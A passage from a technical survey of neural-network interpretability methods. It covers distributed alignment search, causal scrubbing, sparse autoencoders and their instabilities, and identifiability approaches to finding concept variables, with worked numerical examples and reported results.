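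Suppose someone aligned B1 with h1 alone. This neuron is zero both when the pair matches and when the first number is smaller. Swapping its value from the source (1, 3, 4, 4) into the base above therefore changes nothing, and the answer stays "false" where the causal model predicts "true". Over all 100 million swaps, this alignment has an IIA of 70.75%, so an alignment that finds only part of the right unit can still score well above one half.

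### When the variables cut across neurons

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own neurons. Training seldom produces such a tidy arrangement, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what goes wrong with a two-neuron network. It takes two inputs that are 0 or 1 and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

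H1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2  H2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

The answer is "true" if H1 + H2 exceeds 1.8. This rule works for all four input pairs because the sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise.

To test whether H1 stores the first input, we run the network on the base input (0, 1) and replace its H1 activation with the one from the source input (1, 1). A causal model with one variable for each input predicts "true", because the swap sets the first variable to 1 and the second is already 1. The base activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and the source's H1 is 0.60, so the sum after the swap is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. This is too low for "true", so the network outputs "false", which doesn't match the causal model's prediction.

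The activations still encode the first input, but along the direction (0.94, 0.34). The base has the value 0 along this direction and the source has the value 1. To swap that value, we add the direction to the base's activations, which gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88 and the answer is "true", as predicted. The causal model was correct, and the earlier swap failed because it targeted single neurons.

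### Distributed alignment search

In a larger network, nobody knows the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds it by training. Geiger and colleagues start with a network that has finished learning its task, and choose a causal model, a layer, and the number of dimensions for each variable. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Sample a base and a source, decide which variable to swap, and run the causal model to get the predicted answer.
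2. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations in the chosen layer.
3. Rotate both sets of activations with the same matrix, R. This gives new coordinates, each of which can mix all the neurons.
4. Replace the coordinates reserved for the variable in the base with those from the source. If each variable has eight dimensions, coordinates 1 to 8 might belong to B1 and 9 to 16 to B2. Leave the rest alone.
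5. Rotate back, let the network finish its run, and read off the answer.
6. Compare this answer with the predicted one and adjust R to reduce the error. The network's weights and the causal model stay fixed.
7. After many rounds, test the final rotation on pairs that played no part in training, and report the IIA.

For a single variable, steps 3 to 5 amount to the formula

new activations = R⁻¹(P₀ R h(base) + P₁ R h(source))

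where h stands for the activations, P₁ keeps only the variable's coordinates, and P₀ keeps only the others. If the variable has a single dimension with direction r, of length one, the formula reduces to h(base) + [r · h(source) − r · h(base)] r. This is the same replacement along a direction that Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the network answered correctly every time, even for objects absent from its training data. With 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions for each of the two verdicts, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first hidden layer. Those two subspaces together fill the layer, but two dimensions per verdict still gave 97%.

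Searching over groups of neurons without a rotation gave 60% at best in the same layer. Replacing the learned rotation with the closest match between variables and single neurons gave 73%. In the third layer, DAS fell to 50%, which is chance, presumably because the network had already combined the verdicts. The reported figures are the best of three runs and come from the pairs used to train the rotation, so they measure how well a rotation can fit rather than how well it generalises. The researchers also set aside 19,200 test pairs, compared with 640,000 for training.

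### A perfect score for a label that was too abstract

In the equality network, a subspace labelled "first pair equal" might store the two objects and leave the comparison to later layers. To check, Geiger and colleagues kept this subspace fixed and trained another rotation inside it to find the identity of the first object. The IIA was about 50%, so the subspace seems to store the result of the comparison itself.

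They ran the same check on BERT after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differ by one word. For instance, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". The causal model had a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "taxi" implies "car". Using DAS, they found a 256-dimensional subspace for this variable in layer 9, with an IIA of 100%.

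However, half the dimensions of that subspace were enough to swap the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 98%. The researchers concluded that the subspace represents the identities of the two words, with no separate record of how they are related. The label "implies" had passed the causal test perfectly, but further testing supported a different label. In this case, the researchers had a specific alternative in mind and could test it.

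### A price check in a language model

The original method needs a separate run for every subspace size, which is impractical for large models. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for these runs with a variant called Boundless DAS. Every rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to mix in. With a weight of 0.7, for example, a base value of 0 and a source value of 1 give 0.7. The weights depend on the boundaries between the variables' subspaces, which training can adjust along with the rotation. The weights move towards 0 or 1 during training, and the researchers round them for the final test.

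They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters that follows instructions. The prompt asked it to answer yes only if a price lay within a given range, such as between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote four causal models that would all solve the task perfectly:

| Causal model | What a swap transfers | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
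|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both bounds | whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | the middle of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | both bounds together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

For example, suppose the base input has a range of 3 to 8 dollars and a price of 2 dollars, so the answer is no because the price is too low. The source input has a range of 1 to 6 dollars and a price of 4 dollars, which is above the lower bound. If we replace the base's value for "above the lower bound" with the source's, the lower-bound model predicts yes, because 2 dollars is below the base's upper bound of 8.

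The scores of 0.70 and 0.72 in the table are only 0.10 and 0.12 above what a random rotation achieves, while the two models based on bounds score at least 0.36 above it. Those two could hardly score much higher, because the causal models make no mistakes and Alpaca does. The 0.90 exceeds Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes puts Alpaca in a better state than the original input did. Each figure is the best result across several layers, text positions and training runs.

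Wu and colleagues also tested the subspaces in settings they weren't trained on. A subspace trained on prompts with the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. For the model with both bounds, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.83 when they added irrelevant text before the prompt, and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. The result with "True" and "False" is good evidence that the subspaces don't merely store the word Alpaca is about to write.

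These transfer tests were necessary. When the researchers ran the search on a similarly sized network with random weights, it reached an IIA of up to 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most frequent answer. They could also find a subspace that made this network produce "dog" and "give" in place of yes and no. Its IIA fell to zero on every transfer test. Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder form of the problem in untrained equality networks, where the score rose above chance once the layer was many times larger than the input.

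A rotation is also a fairly restricted kind of alignment map, which helps keep such accidents rare. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that almost any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. Because of the restriction, however, DAS can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store variables this way, though Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

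### Other ways to use the swaps

Even with Boundless DAS, the researchers had to try many layers and positions. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this search with a hypernetwork, a network whose output configures an analysis of another network. Given a concept, such as a person's year of birth, the hypernetwork picks the positions in the text where the model represents it and constructs the features to swap there. With Llama3-8B, this method gave the best results at the time on RAVEL, a benchmark for separating concepts in a model's activations.

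Sun and colleagues discuss a risk of using a powerful network for more of the search. The hypernetwork might add information to the model under study instead of finding what is already there. For instance, if it had learned to predict the answer, it could construct a feature that pushes the model towards that answer. The swap would then succeed without showing anything about how the model stores years of birth.

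Causal scrubbing, from Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis with swaps that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is correct. Under the equality model, all that matters about a pair is whether its numbers match. For the base (5, 5, 2, 7), we can take h1 and h2 from any input whose first pair matches, such as (8, 8, 1, 6), and h3 and h4 from any input whose second pair differs, such as (3, 1, 9, 6). The hidden layer becomes 0, 0, 3, 0, which gives y = 0.03, so the answer is still "false".

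If the hypothesis wrongly treated the first pair as irrelevant, we could take h1 and h2 from any input, and the answer would often change. Scrubbing detects distinctions that a hypothesis leaves out, but it can fail to detect unnecessary ones that the hypothesis includes. For example, a hypothesis on which the exact gap matters would also pass, because replacing a gap of 5 with another gap of 5 doesn't change the answer.

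Interchange intervention training uses the training objective behind DAS to make a network fit a given causal model. Researchers decide in advance which neurons should represent which variable, then adjust the network's weights until its answers after swaps match the causal model's. Like a concept bottleneck, this builds the given concepts into the network, but it also trains what the network does with each concept, which an ordinary bottleneck doesn't specify.

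### What the researcher supplies

The two main experiments show how much of an alignment exists before the search begins.

| | Equality network, DAS | Alpaca, Boundless DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | chosen: one verdict per pair | chosen: one or two comparisons with the bounds |
| Values | chosen: true, false | chosen: true, false |
| Answers expected after a swap | computed from the causal model | computed from the causal model |
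| Layer | chosen: three tried | chosen: seven tried |
| Position in the text | not applicable | chosen: many tried |
| Size of the subspace | chosen: several tried | learned |
| Orientation of the subspace | learned | learned |

DAS discovers a location in the network for a label that the researcher has imported. The network's activations determine only the learned entries and the final score. The search uses pairs of inputs and an expected answer for each pair, not the word "equal", and the expected answers come from a causal model that the researchers wrote beforehand. When Wu and colleagues switched from the lower-bound model to the midpoint model, the same kind of search on the same network returned a subspace for "midpoint".

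Tests on the network can still show that the label is wrong. "Midpoint" scored little better than a random rotation, a result the researchers' choices could not have guaranteed. Passing such a test is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the unit has to affect the output as the causal model predicts, on many combinations of inputs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a reason to think that such a label is more than a convenient name. They draw on a common view in philosophy, that an internal state gets its meaning from its causal role. They say that a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can be mistaken. The neurons h3 and h4 arguably meet all three conditions for "the second pair is equal". Their values depend on whether the numbers match, the later layers use them to compute the answer,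 and if we force them to zero when the numbers differ, the network treats the pair as equal and answers wrongly. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that, on this account, the neurons inherit the variable's content, provided that the inputs and outputs already have a meaning.

That is a good argument for keeping a label that has passed the test, but someone must still propose the property before anyone can check the conditions. The condition about mistakes also depends on the researcher's choice of causal model. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of unequal numbers as equal. We could say that it misrepresents this pair, or we could write a slightly more complicated causal model that includes this exception, which would fit the network perfectly and leave no mistake to explain. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler model may be the better explanation, for example because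 it predicts more, but the complicated model fits the results of the swaps better.

A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the variable might be absent, the network might store it in a form that no rotation can isolate, or the researcher might have asked about the wrong variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes having to choose which alignments to test as a clear limitation of the earlier methods, since a wrong choice can miss structure that is there. DAS automates the choice of subspace, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can test only the causal models they think of. If Alpaca solved some of the prompts by a shortcut that none of their four models included, all four could score below 100% without showing what was missing. Learning the variables from the network as well would take a different kind of method.

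## Splitting activations into units without given concepts

A researcher can also start without a hypothesis and look for patterns that recur in a network's activations. Early examples come from image models. ACE (2019) sorts the activations of image regions into clusters with K-means, so each region belongs to exactly one cluster. CRAFT (2023) uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each activation as a sum of patterns that can add up but never cancel. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, show that these methods and sparse autoencoders all solve versions of one problem:

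activations ≈ codes × dictionary

The dictionary is a list of directions, and each activation's code gives the amount of each direction in that activation. In ACE, a code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In CRAFT, no number in the codes or the dictionary is negative. In a sparse autoencoder, a small network computes the code, which has only a few non-zero numbers.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

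Peng and colleagues describe the idea behind sparse autoencoders this way: a large collection of text covers many topics, but a single sentence touches on only a few. The dictionary can therefore have far more entries than the layer has neurons, as long as each activation uses only a handful of them. Researchers usually call these entries features. Barez and colleagues point out that the approach builds on decades of work on sparse coding.

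The encoder takes an activation x and computes a value for every feature. The decoder then adds up the features' directions in those amounts, which gives the rebuilt activation x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's are tables of weights, the b's are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts all of them to reduce the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

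The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activation of the features, and λ sets how much it counts. Researchers fix the length of each direction at one, because tiny values of f combined with very long directions would otherwise avoid the penalty.

This example uses the three-neuron layer in which the word "wonderful" produces (2, 1, 4), and a dictionary of four features. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and all constants are zero.

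| Feature | Direction | Score on (2, 1, 4) | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −2.6 | 0 |

Two features are active, and the rebuilt activation is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 4 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 4). It differs from the original by 0.8 in the first neuron and 0.6 in the second, so the squared error is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 1.6.

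The penalty also makes active features too weak. Lowering feature 3 from 4 to 3.95 slightly increases the error but reduces the total loss. The TopK variant avoids this by training on the error alone, without the penalty. It keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. K = 2 would give the same result as above, while K = 1 would keep only feature 3 and rebuild (0, 0, 4), with an error of 5.

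The loss does not depend on what a feature means. Feature 1 is the direction that stood for praise in this toy layer, but the autoencoder only gives it a number. The loss also does not depend on how the network's later layers use the activation, so a feature that has no effect on the output can reduce the loss as much as one that determines the output.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that people interpret a feature through the examples that activate it, and that the feature's direction alone does not determine this set of examples. Under ReLU, the set also depends on the feature's constant, which acts as a threshold. Under TopK, it also depends on the other features, because a feature with a positive score stays off whenever K others score higher.

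### Different features from different random seeds

Training starts from random weights, which depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The autoencoders differed only in their seed, since each had 32,768 features and processed the same text in the same order.

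The features come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly lenient because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

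Only 42% of the features were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the proportion of features without a counterpart. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unshared features were harder to describe on average, but some were clear, so they are not all noise. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting which texts activate it. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and a different description. A researcher with only the second dictionary might never have found the first feature.

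Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more active features per input, and more overlap with longer training. Autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries and the same penalty had reported more than 90% overlap. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the shape of the loss, which has many separate low points where training can end up. It makes sense to train several dictionaries and trust the recurring features more, although a feature can recur without affecting the network's output.

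### Features that split

Larger dictionaries often divide a broad feature into narrower ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, this feature split into separate ones for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

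The loss explains why this happens. In the example above, a feature pointing along (2, 1, 4) would rebuild the activation perfectly with a value of about 4.58, so the loss would drop from 1.6 to 0.46. But that feature would represent only the word "wonderful". A small dictionary has room only for patterns that are useful across many inputs, while a large one can also include special cases like this.

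Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one feature for tokens (words or parts of words) starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and someone who needs a single feature for the letter can combine them.

### Features with holes in them

The same researchers found a more troublesome kind of splitting in dictionaries for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and activated on most such tokens. However, it did not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word. A feature specific to "short" activated instead.

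Chanin and colleagues tested whether this second feature also carried the information about the first letter. They had trained a probe to find the "starts with S" direction, and the "short" feature was only slightly aligned with it (cosine similarity 0.12). This was about a fifth of the main feature's alignment, but the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along that direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed the probe's direction from the feature, setting it to zero had no significant effect, so they concluded that the "short" feature had absorbed the general one for this word.

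Feature absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, and the word "short" contains one unit of each. Two separate features reconstruct this activation with a total value of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs it equally well with a value of √2 ≈ 1.41. Merging the features therefore lowers the penalty, and under TopK it lets another feature be active. This works because "short" never occurs without its first letter. In artificial data with four known features, absorption appeared once researchers made one feature occur only with another.

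They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Absorption makes labels hard to check because the errors are among the texts where the feature is off. A person who looks only at the texts that activate the "starts with S" feature sees only correct examples.

### Is there one correct dictionary?

Many researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). The differences between random seeds already count against uniqueness, so they tested completeness and atomicity.

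Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by inserting features from a larger dictionary into it. If the error falls, the inserted feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice. In GPT-2, features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with a dictionary half the size, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. One of the 657 was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3.

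To test whether features are atomic, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and represented each original feature with about four of them. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

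They explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only one. This representation is sparser, but "blue square" is not a basic unit because it combines a colour and a shape.

The meta-SAE supports the claim that large dictionaries contain compound features more strongly than the claim that its own parts are basic. It reproduced only 55% of the variation in the original directions, and its parts, like the original features, depend on the chosen size and sparsity. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found canonical units and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

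### Dictionaries designed to be more stable

Later work has tried to remove these problems by changing how the dictionary learns. Fel and colleagues observed that an ordinary autoencoder can place its directions anywhere, even far from any real activation. Their archetypal version requires every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations. There are too many activations to use them all, so they average over 32,000 cluster centres instead. A relaxed version allows small deviations from these averages. They compared the methods on DINOv2, an image model, training each with four random seeds.

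| Method | Variation reproduced | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The archetypal dictionary is as consistent as the older factorisation methods and nearly as accurate as TopK. However, the published pseudocode starts each entry at a cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres also start from the same point. Some of the agreement between runs may come from this shared starting point rather than from the network. Separate evidence suggests that the archetypal features are better. In the largest dictionaries for another image model, ViT, the closest archetypal features had an average alignment of 0.50 with the directions the model uses to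 choose a class, compared with 0.29 for TopK.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) addresses absorption by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, then the first 6,144 must do the same, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss sums the errors at every size. If an early feature for female names left out "Lily", a later feature for that name could fill the gap only in the larger dictionaries, and the error in the smaller ones would remain. Training therefore pushes the early feature to stay general.

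With an average of 40 active features per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that lets the number of active features vary between inputs. It needed one feature for each first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. However, it reproduced 70% of the variation in the activations, down from 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

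In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspect that the encoder causes part of the inconsistency. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The second feature alone can reconstruct it. But an encoder that measures the activation along each direction returns 0.6 and 1, which reconstructs (1.2, 0.8, 0). Training can correct some of these errors, but the encoder still has to use one formula for every input. Choi and colleagues replace the encoder with a separate search for the best feature values for each activation, and use those values to update the dictionary.

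Across four small models and several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, the average similarity between runs was 0.84. That is 17.6% higher than the average of six existing designs, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. For the features' values on each input, similarity was 13.3% higher than with the best design. On artificial data, methods that gave more consistent dictionaries also recovered the planted features better. This suggests that consistency is worth pursuing, though it doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct or prevent splitting. A feature for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six features in a dictionary four times the size, and those six responded to details such as fur, tails and muzzles.

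### A test for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that true features exist. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions, which they call atoms, from one fixed list. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can rebuild all the activations exactly with fewer features per input. A smaller dictionary could rebuild them exactly only by using at least twice as many features for some inputs.

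The proof requires the atoms' strengths to vary freely, which explains why the result seems to contradict the example of the coloured shapes, where compound features needed only one active feature instead of two. A "blue square" feature contains blue and square in a fixed ratio, so it can't exactly rebuild an activation that has a lot of blue and only a little square. If colours and shapes are either present or absent, the condition fails and the compound feature works. Whether the theorem applies to a real network therefore depends partly on how the network's features vary.

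The theory also predicts that dictionaries too small to hold every atom should, with a suitable number of active features, recover the most common atoms first and add rarer ones as they grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, using the same similarity threshold as Paulo and Belrose, 0.7.

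This result is compatible with the findings of Leask and colleagues, who asked how much of a larger dictionary was missing from a smaller one, rather than how much of the smaller one survives in the larger. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary, so most of the largest dictionary's features have not been shown to be stable across sizes.

The theory also predicts that broad features lost to splitting return in still larger dictionaries. In a dictionary of size 512, one feature for words starting with "a" activated on 96% of those starting with "ab". At size 2,048, the corresponding feature activated on only 24%, because a separate "ab" feature covered the rest. In the largest dictionaries, a general "a" feature reappeared. The decline disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features per input as the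 largest ones. They suggest that splitting may result mostly from allowing too few active features. This fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser dictionaries have more absorption. However, the evidence on splitting comes from embedding models, and the layers inside a chatbot may behave differently.

### Assumptions that come with the method

None of these methods needs a list of concepts, but each relies on choices that limit which units it can find. One such choice is the number of active features per input. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used 32 for their smaller dictionaries and 128 for the largest, and their result for the letter "a" shows that this setting can determine whether a broad feature exists. Dictionary size similarly affects whether a researcher finds one feature for golden retrievers or six, and neither result is wrong.

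Linearity is a deeper assumption, because every design in this section rebuilds activations by adding directions. A concept that needs a subspace, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, has to be spread over several features, and someone has to notice that they belong together. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU feature can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept's examples from all others. Requiring several features to be active at once allows more complicated shapes, but even with a larger dictionary this fails if examples of something else lie between the concept's own examples.

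The researcher also chooses the text used to train the dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained dictionaries of the same size on different collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across pairs of collections. The median match was 1% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, so sparse dictionaries depend much less on the data than that method does. Even so, at least two fifths of their directions had no match. For example, dictionaries trained on ordinary text lack a good refusal feature. A researcher can find one without naming refusal in advance, but only by including text in which a model refuses.

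## Finding variables by their effects or by a logical constraint

Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so accurate reconstruction does not show which one matches the network's own variables. Some researchers therefore look for variables that also meet another requirement, such as changing the network's behaviour or obeying a rule of logic, still without using concept labels.

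### Why data alone cannot pick out the variables

Suppose every text has a degree of politeness, z1, and a degree of technicality, z2. The two vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A layer with two neurons stores one in each. Now define two other variables by turning the axes 45 degrees:

u1 = (z1 + z2) ÷ √2  u2 = (z2 − z1) ÷ √2

A text with politeness 1 and technicality 1 has u1 = 1.41 and u2 = 0. Like politeness and technicality, u1 and u2 are independent, follow the same bell curve, and describe the activations completely. A plot of the activations is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so collecting more texts does not help tell the two pairs of variables apart. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) shows that every rotation fits such data. Independent component analysis, the classical way to separate mixed signals,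 therefore works only if at most one source follows a bell curve.

Variables with other distributions don't have this problem if the network mixes them linearly, but they do if the mixing can take any form. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are then always infinitely many solutions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes how to construct some of them by reshaping each variable into a bell curve, rotating, and reshaping back. For two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, a 45-degree rotation turns the pair (0.84, 0.50) into (0.76, 0.24). The new variables are again independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the old ones.

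In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version for independent variables with any continuous distribution. The original and the mixed variables can produce identical data, so a method that recovers one set scrambles the other. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to tell without labels which models had separated the factors well.

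The theorem covers arbitrary data, so it doesn't rule out methods that exploit some special structure, provided the method assumes that structure and the data has it. Sparse autoencoders assume that few features are active at a time. The methods below make other assumptions, and some come with proofs that the variables are identifiable, meaning that the data allows only one answer apart from the order and scale of the variables. Even a perfect result of this kind gives a variable only a number, such as "variable 2", and not a concept name, such as "politeness".

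### Changes that alter a model's behaviour

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's behaviour. In its main example, a language model reads a short biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer yes for lawyers and no for painters. For medium-income occupations, such as accounting, it answers yes more often for men than for women. This gives four classes of behaviour: high-income occupations, men in medium-income occupations, women in medium-income occupations, and low-income occupations.

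To move a biography from the second class to the third, it is enough to change the gender. To move it from the first to the fourth, it is enough to change the occupation. The key assumption is that every concept behind the behaviour is the only one that has to change between some pair of classes. The method adds a small layer that turns the model's activations into a few numbers, ẑ, and trains it on two objectives:

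1. A linear classifier should be able to predict the behaviour class from ẑ.
2. For classes k and l, some pair of examples should differ by a shift, δ, with only one non-zero entry. Training minimises ‖ẑ(example from l) − ẑ(example from k) − δ‖² for the best-fitting pair, and learns δ as well.

The second objective rules out rotated versions of ẑ, which the first alone allows. If one number in ẑ stands for gender and the other for occupation, a one-unit change in gender changes only the first number. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same change moves both numbers by 0.71, which a shift in a single entry cannot match. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the two objectives together recover the concepts up to order and scale.

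The test used real biographies with annotated gender and occupation. The score is the mean correlation coefficient, the average strength of the correlation between each recovered variable and the true variable paired with it. A perfect score is 1.

| Language model | Trained to rebuild its input | Also trained to predict behaviour | With the single-change objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
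| Qwen-7B | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The improvement is large, but only the activations came from the language models. The researchers simulated the behaviour from the annotations. The boundary between the second and third behaviour classes exactly separates medium-income men from medium-income women, so the classes gave the method a good deal of information about gender without naming it.

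Goyal and colleagues also compared their method with published sparse autoencoders for Llama. Even when they used the true labels to choose the best feature for each concept, the features scored at most 0.76 for keeping the concepts apart, compared with 0.86 for their method. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited because those autoencoders weren't trained to predict this behaviour.

In a case study without known answers, the researchers sorted prompts into three classes by how likely Llama was to refuse them, and trained a two-number layer on those classes. They then plotted harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that look harmful. The groups lined up with the axes. The method did not name the axes, so the researchers looked at which prompts lay where and interpreted the axes as "harmfulness" and "topic".

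### Differences between pairs of texts

We don't need behaviour classes if we can observe concepts changing between texts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The description, colour and texture change, while the shape and the object stay the same. If the model represents concepts as directions that add up, subtracting one text's activation from the other's removes everything the two texts share.

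A sparse shift autoencoder rebuilds this difference, d, instead of the activation itself. Its encoder and decoder are both linear, and it solves the problem

minimise the average of ‖d − rebuilt d‖²
while keeping the average number of non-zero entries in the code at or below β

In practice, the researchers limit the sum of the entries' absolute values, because a count is hard to optimise.

Their proof requires that, for every concept, some pairs leave it fixed, and that together those pairs change all the other concepts. A single pair can change many concepts, even all but one. The directions of the changing concepts must also be linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than neurons. Finally, β must equal the true average number of changes, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

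The method cannot separate two concepts that always change together. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always vary together. The autoencoder might recover a combination of the two, and someone inspecting a few examples could easily call it "sentiment".

Joshi and colleagues compared the method with ordinary sparse autoencoders and with linear probes, which use concept labels. These are the mean correlation coefficients for Gemma-2-2B:

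| Pairs of texts | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, only the language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Single words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
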